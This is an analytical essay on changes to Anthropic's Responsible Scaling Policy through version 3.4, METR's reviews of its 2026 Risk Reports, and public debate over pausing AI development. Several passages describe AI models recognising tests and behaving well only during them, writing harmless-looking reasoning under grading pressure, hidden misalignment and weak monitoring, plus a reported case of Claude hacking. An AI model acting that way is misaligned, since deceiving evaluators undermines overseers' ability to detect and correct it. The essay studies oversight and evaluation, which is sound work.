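Anthropic made one more change in version 3.1, which it did not credit to readers. Version 3.0 had required "separate internal reviewers" to give comprehensive feedback on each Risk Report. Version 3.1 only requires Anthropic to ask for comprehensive internal feedback, which it may use to improve the report. Without the word "separate", the text no longer guarantees that the people who check a report are different from those who wrote it, though it makes sense to let the writers fix mistakes their colleagues find. Anthropic's changelog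 described this as a change in how it uses feedback, and its web page did not mention it.

### The threshold for new weapons

In version 3.3, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new types of chemical and biological weapons. It said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern" but did not say who, if anyone, had objected to the old wording.

| | Versions 3.0 to 3.2 | From version 3.3 |
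|---|---|---|
| How much the model helps | Significantly helps people make or obtain a weapon and use it | Stands in for rare human expertise, from the design of a weapon to its use |
| Whom it helps | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| How much harm could follow | Far more than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | As much as COVID-19, or more |

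Under the new wording, Anthropic asks whether the team could use the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. "Otherwise" means if the best AI models available were those of 2023. Version 2.0 also used a fixed date.

ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record kept by a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, notes that Anthropic called the change a clarification and not a substantive revision in the system card, the safety document published with Claude Opus 4.8. That description is hard to accept, because the change can affect whether a model crosses the threshold, in either direction. A model that saves a weapons team months of work but still leaves it dependent on a leading specialist might well have crossed the old threshold, but it does not cross the new one. A model that could replace the specialist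 for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one, which required far greater damage.

Whether this makes the policy stricter depends on which kind of model is developed first. The new wording is more precise, which gives testers a clearer question to answer. But a model that gives only partial help is now less likely to meet the threshold, and such models may be the more common case while models are still improving. Anthropic did not change the safeguards it promises once a model crosses the threshold.

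### When an outsider must review a Risk Report

Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to commission an external review only if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version leaves out so much that a reasonable safety researcher could not judge whether the conclusions were right. Anthropic itself decides whether the model has passed the threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the public version leaves out that much.

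Williams and Freund called these conditions narrow. Karnofsky's post included a more direct version of this complaint: why not require external review straight away? He answered that such review was high-stakes and untested. A reviewer would have the credibility to make public judgements about private information, and if those judgements were unreasonable, Anthropic would struggle to reply without revealing the information. The company had almost no experience of such reviews beyond a partial trial that covered one of the four dangers.

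He also thought suitable reviewers would be hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits best qualified to do the work. Government agencies were unlikely to want to comment publicly on particular companies. He argued that promising to commission reviews later would push Anthropic to practise now and show potential reviewers that there would be demand.

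The worry about donors is strong, because a non-profit that hopes for money from Anthropic's staff has a reason to go easy on Anthropic even if it owns no shares in the company. But this conflict of interest will still exist when a model crosses the threshold, and it may be worse if the staff are richer by then. The worry therefore supports finding reviewers early more than it supports waiting to require them.

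Karnofsky conceded the main point. He wrote that the trigger "would ideally be somewhat lower/earlier", blamed its position partly on a lack of time, and said Anthropic might refine it in "an RSP v3.1 or something". None of the four amendments moved it earlier. Both conditions remain in version 3.4, and because Anthropic raised the automated-research threshold, the trigger now comes later, if anything.

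Under version 3.2, however, Anthropic must also have all or part of a Risk Report reviewed if the trust asks, whatever its models can do. The trust must approve the reviewers, whereas before Anthropic only had to consult it. The trust can therefore block a reviewer who seems too friendly to the company, but it cannot appoint its own. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly on training, test results and safeguards, which should help it judge when to request a review.

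This partly meets the complaint. A review can now happen earlier, but only if the trust wants one, and it may be private, so the public might never hear of it. Anthropic has gone further than its rules. In May, before the policy required any review, METR (2026) published a review of the automated-research section of the February report.

Anthropic must send the report to a reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewer looks at whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is and what would reduce the risk further. The reviewer also says whether the redactions are reasonable and whether they hide anything that matters to a disagreement. Anthropic may not restrict what the reviewer publishes, except for confidential details, so the reviewer can publish complaints about how the company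 behaved during the review.

However, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before the reviewer sees it. The reviewer's comments may appear more than a month after that, so a review can embarrass the company but not delay its decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this.

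In version 3.4, Anthropic also clarified that it may divide a report among several reviewers, as long as at least one of them sees each section. This lets a biologist assess the weapons section and a computer security expert assess another. But there might then be no outsider who reads the whole report and notices where one section undermines another.

### Who sees the full report

In version 3.4, Anthropic stopped promising unredacted Risk Reports to all regular-clearance staff. At least 200 employees now see the unredacted reports, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. The company's worry about sensitive material is plausible, because information shared with several thousand people is likely to leak.

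But the policy also relies on these readers. In the section on external review, Anthropic notes that many employees will see the unredacted report and can object if the public version hides too much. Fewer employees can now do this, though two hundred is still a lot, and Anthropic does not say how it will choose them. The check would be more convincing if the company promised to include people from outside the teams that write the reports.

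As partial compensation, Anthropic must now disclose that each redaction exists and aim to give a brief reason for it. It said its previous Risk Report already did this. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of the Risk Reports, because the August report revealed a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose. He added the condition "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

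Anthropic also changed what a report must cover. Under version 3.1, a report covered every model publicly available when the report was published. Reports now describe the situation on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication, so that staff can be thorough without adding last-minute news. A report published on 31 August could leave out a model released on 10 August, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if that model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

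The rules for models used only inside the company have become narrower too. Version 3.1 required Anthropic to cover such a model in a report if it posed significant new risks of any of the four kinds. By version 3.4, only risks from misaligned AI or automated research counted. An internal model that was unusually good at designing weapons might not appear in a report until Anthropic released it. Employees are unlikely to misuse such a model, but someone could steal it and use it for that purpose.

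On 24 March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy, introduced internally in February, on how staff can report possible breaches of the RSP. It added more ways to report a problem and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal option is useful because someone unsure how to read a clause may not want to accuse a colleague formally.

The publication also gave a LessWrong reader what they had asked for in May 2024, though Anthropic did not mention the request. Under version 3, the company must investigate reports promptly and update the board on them every quarter, but it says only that it "may" tell the public about confirmed violations that involve a serious safety risk. In version 2.0, it had promised to publish information about possible breaches periodically.

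### Other requests

Readers and researchers made several more specific requests after version 3.0. Williams and Freund suggested the ones about board approval, staffing and reviewing organisations.

| Request | Position in version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Make the company act on its finding about risks and benefits | Not adopted. Anthropic must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide what to do |
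| Disclose delays | Not adopted. Risk Reports must cover changes to safeguards and missed Roadmap goals, but not delays |
| Require board approval to deploy models above a set level of ability | Partly met since version 3.0. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger from other companies' models |
| Set a minimum for staff or spending on Roadmap goals | Not adopted. The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees whether resources are "sufficient", but there is no minimum |
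| Help to create organisations that can review Risk Reports | Not adopted. Anthropic says it will work toward regular reviews but promises no support for new reviewers |
| Strengthen the commitments that depend on competitors | Not adopted. The three commitments are the same as in version 3.0 |

Karnofsky rejected the last request because, he wrote, Anthropic often cannot tell how careful its competitors are, so a stricter promise might force it into a costly pause that nobody thought was a good idea. The company does not appear to have answered the other requests publicly. Williams and Freund thought that board approval and a minimum for staffing or spending would burden Anthropic relatively little and make it meaningfully more accountable.

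A rule about disclosing delays would probably also be a small burden, since Anthropic announced its delay in November without such a rule. The rule would matter more for a delay that the company would rather not explain, such as one caused by a failed safeguard.

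## Autumn 2026: METR's review and Dario Amodei's reply to critics

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and offered Risk Reports and outside review instead. METR had already reviewed part of the February report. In the autumn of 2026, METR published two reviews of the August report and had very different access for each. That autumn, Dario Amodei also replied to a critic by name, Anthropic told investors that it had met the automated-research threshold, and Amodei began to argue publicly for slower AI development.

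### The case for "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is 186 pages long and covers the company's models up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic reported a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* pointed out that Anthropic had called this risk very low in February. Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release.

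Anthropic based the rating on eight claims. These five carry most of the argument:

- Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which they would need to do serious harm unnoticed.
- The misalignment it already knows about would cause little expected harm.
- Severe hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely.
- Severe hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations would also cause little expected harm.
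- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would probably stop it, though Anthropic is less sure of this for misalignment that appears everywhere.

Anthropic based its claim about misalignment that appears everywhere on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, its training of the current models, and its alignment tests. It thought some of this evidence, taken alone, made such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Combining the different kinds of evidence supports "very unlikely" only if they are fairly independent. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them could make several kinds misleading at once. Anthropic acknowledged this danger, and listed among the report's limitations that models might notice tests more often than it believed.

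The company also admitted to mistakes that weaken its case. In Mowshowitz's account of the report, Anthropic had exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot", and had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Grading pressure can teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning whatever it goes on to do, which leaves staff less able to learn from reading it.

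### Why METR agreed and was still not reassured

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

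A reviewer can accept the conclusion and still think poorly of the evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. The company's methods give a rating of "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low, but also 60% of the time when it is high. A "low" rating should then reduce the reviewer's estimate only to about 14%. To be more confident that the risk is low, the reviewer needs some other reason, and METR's was that the models were not capable enough.

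METR's main reason for agreeing will not last, because Anthropic keeps building more capable models. Anthropic warned in the report that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. If they do, that reason could disappear between one report and the next, leaving only the methods METR did not trust.

METR's review also suggests that the public version of Anthropic's Risk Report gave even careful readers too favourable a picture of how well the company monitors its models. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of that version led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Mowshowitz had praised the August report on the assumption that Anthropic was not leaving out the worst without saying so. METR did not accuse the company of hiding anything improperly, and there can be good reasons to keep weaknesses in monitoring private.

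Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues said they changed none of their conclusions before publication. It counts in Anthropic's favour that it allowed such a critical review to be published. But the company may restrict only confidential details in the external reviews that the RSP requires, so a review subject to a veto would not have met the policy's standard.

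### What Anthropic did about METR's criticism

METR's criticism of the February report seems to have led to changes. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR then published an updated review accounting for changes it expected Anthropic to make, and said it would review the section again if the final public text differed in ways that affected its opinion.

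This is a better answer than a press statement because readers can compare the old argument with the new one. Anthropic is not known to have promised a similar revision after the October review. Its closest thing to a response came five days before the review was published, so Anthropic could not have been replying to the published text, though it may already have seen a draft.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said it wanted to "close the gap" between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

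EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six employees received company equipment and workspace, and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes. It can still require METR to redact sensitive information in categories set in advance, and it decides which passages qualify.

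Anthropic compared METR's role to that of resident examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. METR has similar access, but it can only publish its opinion, whereas bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it does. Anthropic also invited METR in and could presumably withdraw the invitation.

Anthropic said that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally, which goes somewhat further than the standard Holden Karnofsky had suggested in February. It also aimed to propose by 15 December how governments could help fund such evaluators, secure their access and keep them independent.

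Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, raised more practical concerns. EconoTimes reported her view that evaluators need the right expertise, and that results are hard to compare when evaluators use different methods. Evaluators who test only the model may also miss the effect of the software around it, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Employee-like access helps with this last problem because METR can see the tools Anthropic's staff use, but it does little to make METR's results comparable with another evaluator's results at a different company.

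### Better access, less evidence to publish

Before METR published either review, Cotra (2026), a member of its staff, argued in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that verdicts from evaluators were not enough. Cotra wrote that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models were too vague to verify or disprove. An auditor needs a definite claim and an agreed method to check it. Cotra thought the field had neither, and that evaluators should therefore act more like scientists, gathering new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

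Cotra gave three reasons. Companies mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents, so vague documents slow the industry's progress towards shared standards. Outside scientists have less to gain from speed and might weigh it against safety differently. Published evidence also lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR soon fell well short of this ideal. On 5 November METR published its review of the August report's section on automated research, together with a broader study based on its new access. METR said in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence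 it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to keep private.

METR saw far more in November than in October, when its access was limited, but it could publish much less of what mattered most. In October it had published everything it wanted to. The public therefore got a better-informed opinion from METR in November but had to take more of it on trust.

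Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason and fits the company's argument that society should care about the total risk from every developer. Evidence about how AI speeds up research at Anthropic might well help competitors speed up theirs. But it is commercially valuable, and a company would want to protect it even if it had no bearing on safety. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material Anthropic would have released if safety were its only concern.

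The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Another expert might reasonably interpret it differently, so readers learn less from the verdict and would gain more from seeing the evidence.

### Nathan Calvin's list

In October, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, asked what sort of company Anthropic really was. The immediate cause was a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices, but Calvin's complaint was much broader. Amodei replied publicly and at length. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, listed Calvin's nine points and summarised the answers:

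| Calvin's points | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| An in-house chip team, $500 billion in computing deals, Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks, and heavy internal spending on faster AI research | Ordinary business that predates his call for a slower pace |
| Version 3 of the RSP, which dropped the unilateral commitments to slow or stop | Necessary for flexibility |
| A weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside the RSP, with nothing binding on models used inside the company | Necessary for flexibility |
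| A letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration and not on misaligned goals | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| The remark that "you can't do safety from second place" | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| The draft bill, which would override much state law and make it very hard for the government to block a model | Anthropic could have handled it better |

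Amodei took responsibility for the last three, but suggested that a company acting this fast should expect to make some mistakes. He welcomed the criticism and wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size did not receive it almost daily.

Amodei conceded nothing about the RSP itself. His defence was also less substantial than the one Karnofsky gave in February. Karnofsky had argued that the old promise distorted risk assessments and set goals nobody could reach. Flexibility is a good reason to let staff choose better tests or safeguards as they learn. But Calvin objected that Anthropic no longer has to stop if it cannot give enough assurance about the risk, and a company can keep that requirement while being flexible about its methods.

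Version 2.2 required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals once a model could do a junior researcher's work. In its October review, METR judged a case of roughly this kind far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. The old rule might not have stopped anything, because Anthropic would have judged its own case and could have found it good enough. But an outside verdict like METR's would have given critics strong grounds for saying that the company had not met a condition for going ahead, whereas under version 3 it is only a criticism of a report.

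Calvin's point about the compliance framework may matter more for enforcement. Laws in California and New York require developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Anthropic might reasonably worry that such laws would turn every ambitious sentence in its policy into a legal risk and lead it to promise less. But if the laws apply to the compliance framework and not the RSP, the RSP's stronger promises remain voluntary, and Anthropic can amend them.

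### Whether costly choices settle the argument

Amodei's main reply was that Anthropic's record outweighed Calvin's list. He described a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and its competitors feel pressure to match them. He said this works far better if the company is at the frontier. He also listed choices from the past year that had lost Anthropic money or political support.

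His leading example was Anthropic's role in SB 53, a California law on AI safety. He said the company had supported the bill when regulation was very unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He also cited the company's delay of a model called Mythos, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, its clash with the US defence department, and its gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

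Mowshowitz was delighted that Amodei had answered directly and agreed that these choices had hurt Anthropic a good deal. He believed that other legitimate considerations had forced the company to make several of them, and he did not think any were "nefarious schemes". His overall opinion of Anthropic stayed mixed. He thought it could be the best of the available companies and still not be good enough.

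The list is decent evidence of good intentions, since a company that cared only about profit would probably not have made all these choices. But Calvin was asking what would restrain Anthropic if its judgement were wrong, and most of these choices were made at its own discretion. A long record of sensible choices makes a bad one less likely, but it would not stop Anthropic from making one.

One of Amodei's best examples also supports the old policy. He said Anthropic had very strong safeguards against biological weapons because it had seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help people, and had blocked possible attempts to misuse them. Anthropic first built these safeguards under the ASL-3 rules, which Karnofsky credited with getting the work done. The safeguards therefore show that an if-then commitment, which is roughly what Calvin wanted back, can make a company spend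 money on safety.

Amodei's remarks may also mean that the evidence has grown stronger since February, when Karnofsky said Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological danger was high. Worrying trial results and blocked attempts are the sort of evidence the company once hoped would persuade governments to act, though they don't prove that the risk is high.

The Next Web reported that, according to the August report, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million contractor chats. This gap lasted for eleven months after Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. The site considered it the most serious disclosure in the report, although most coverage led with misalignment.

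Contractors are a smaller group than the public and Anthropic knows who they are, so the danger was probably lower than it appears from the number. But the company had told the public it was applying ASL-3 protections, and few readers would have guessed there was an exception this large. The disclosure also shows why Risk Reports are useful, since outsiders could hardly have discovered the gap themselves.

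### What Anthropic asked of Congress

The draft bill is relevant to the RSP because Anthropic defended version 3 in February by arguing that a company can't safely slow down alone. If so, slowing down safely requires a law, and the details of the law Anthropic asks for become important.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could use an independent evaluator's assessment to support a request that a federal court block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. Critics thought the department would have to prove too much. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but that the standard should not be so high that nobody ever used the power. He also promised to revise the language on overriding state law to make clear that states would keep an important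 role.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, found this much too weak. Cimino had compared the court process with emergency rules for workplace and chemical safety. Mowshowitz answered that those rules deal with ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down before arguing about it. He also noted that the government's only source of information inside the company would probably be an evaluator the company had chosen.

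METR's experience strengthens that last point, because it shows that an evaluator can know a great deal and still be unable to show its evidence to anyone else. A court would need to see the evidence, and Anthropic's voluntary arrangement does not settle whether it could. Amodei's concession covered the bill, and Cimino agreed that the text could be better, so Anthropic moved further on this part of Calvin's criticism than on any other.

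### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

Anthropic's position on automated research changed quickly between August and November. In August the company said its models had not crossed the threshold, though it was less confident than before. On 5 November METR wrote that the July models might plausibly have crossed an "early warning threshold", apparently the same one. By 10 November Anthropic had changed its prospectus to say it had met the threshold. An earlier version said only that it "may imminently meet" it, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article that the site labels as AI-written.

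Techkoll also relayed a *Financial Times* report, published the day before the share sale, that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP. Anthropic must now carry out its own plan for automated research, which consists mainly of security projects, record-keeping, tests and outside review. Its conditional promises to delay also begin to apply, but the activation does not require the company to stop.

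The episode offers some support to both sides of the February argument. Karnofsky had said that staff would find it easier to report that a model had crossed a threshold once doing so no longer meant a ruinous pause. Nine months later Anthropic reported that a model had crossed a threshold, even though it had raised that threshold in July. But the company was also about to sell shares, and securities law punishes misleading statements to investors, so the need for an accurate prospectus may have encouraged candour more than the policy did. The LessWrong writer aysja had warned that an honest finding would change little under the new rules, and Anthropic's finding did not trigger an automatic halt.

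On 18 November the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement condemning Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement, or AI that can build itself. The statement also called for limits on Anthropic's political influence. The signatories included the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman, Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the AI company xAI, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Anthropic had named Hugging Face as a possible evaluator a month earlier.

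Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that recursive self-improvement was the company's competitive advantage.

If Tegmark is right about what investors heard, it matters for the RSP as well as for the company's reputation. One of Anthropic's promises to delay a model past this threshold applies only while the company has a clear lead. If Anthropic told investors that its lead is large, it would have a harder time telling the public that it has no clear lead. It could consistently claim an advantage that falls short of a clear lead, but critics could fairly ask which it believes it has, because its strongest remaining promise depends on the answer.

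### Slowing down, alone and together

Amodei's two essays on pacing, published in September and November, are the biggest change in tone from the company's leadership since version 3. In February Jared Kaplan said Anthropic should not bind itself while competitors raced ahead. By November Amodei was convinced that developers needed to "slow down enough to navigate" the most dangerous period safely.

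The first essay sets out three steps. First, companies would bring in embedded evaluators. Second, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever others did. That step lets outsiders watch the company's work but doesn't slow it. The second step, which would slow AI down, still depends on governments and other companies.

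Amodei still opposes a halt. He has kept the argument Anthropic made in February, which was mainly about careless competitors, and added the need to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. This addition makes pausing alone look worse, but it also gives him a reason to want a deal with China, because without one a slowdown in democratic countries might only give China the lead.

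Amodei did make one promise that sounds unilateral. He wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is much weaker than the commitment in version 2, which treated doubt as a reason to wait, because it lets the company continue until it is convinced that safe AI is impossible. METR's finding that Anthropic cannot confidently rule out misalignment would be a strong reason to wait under version 2, but hardly a reason to stop under Amodei's promise.

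Amodei was more accommodating about the value of being first. Anthropic had argued in February that a developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The remark about second place, which Amodei agreed Anthropic could have handled better, made the same point crudely. In the second essay, he denied that the race to the top meant rushing to build safe AI before others built unsafe AI, and added in a footnote that it still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. He also accepted that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If he is right, a company that falls to second place by slowing down loses less than the February argument implied, and may do some good.

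Events had also weakened Karnofsky's forecast that a company that paused early would look deluded. Cotra noted in September that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models improve by trial and error, to work on safety. They did so after a series of incidents in which models had misbehaved. By then, a number of researchers and industry leaders were calling for a slower pace. A temporary slowdown in one stage of training is far less than the years-long pause Karnofsky had in mind, but it suggests that visible accidents can make caution respectable faster than risk assessments do.

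In the second essay Amodei proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pace of frontier development as a whole. The speed limits partly address the objections of the protesters and the Future of Life Institute to recursive self-improvement, though the protesters want a ban rather than the legal restraints Amodei proposed. In October Cimino had said that some of the ideas about pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become policy language.

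Amodei said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, and hoped "to formalize" them over time. The RSP would be the natural place to do that. Version 3.4, from July, includes neither the embedded evaluators nor any speed limit. Until Anthropic adds them, it can end either one without amending its policy, asking its board or recording the change in the changelog.
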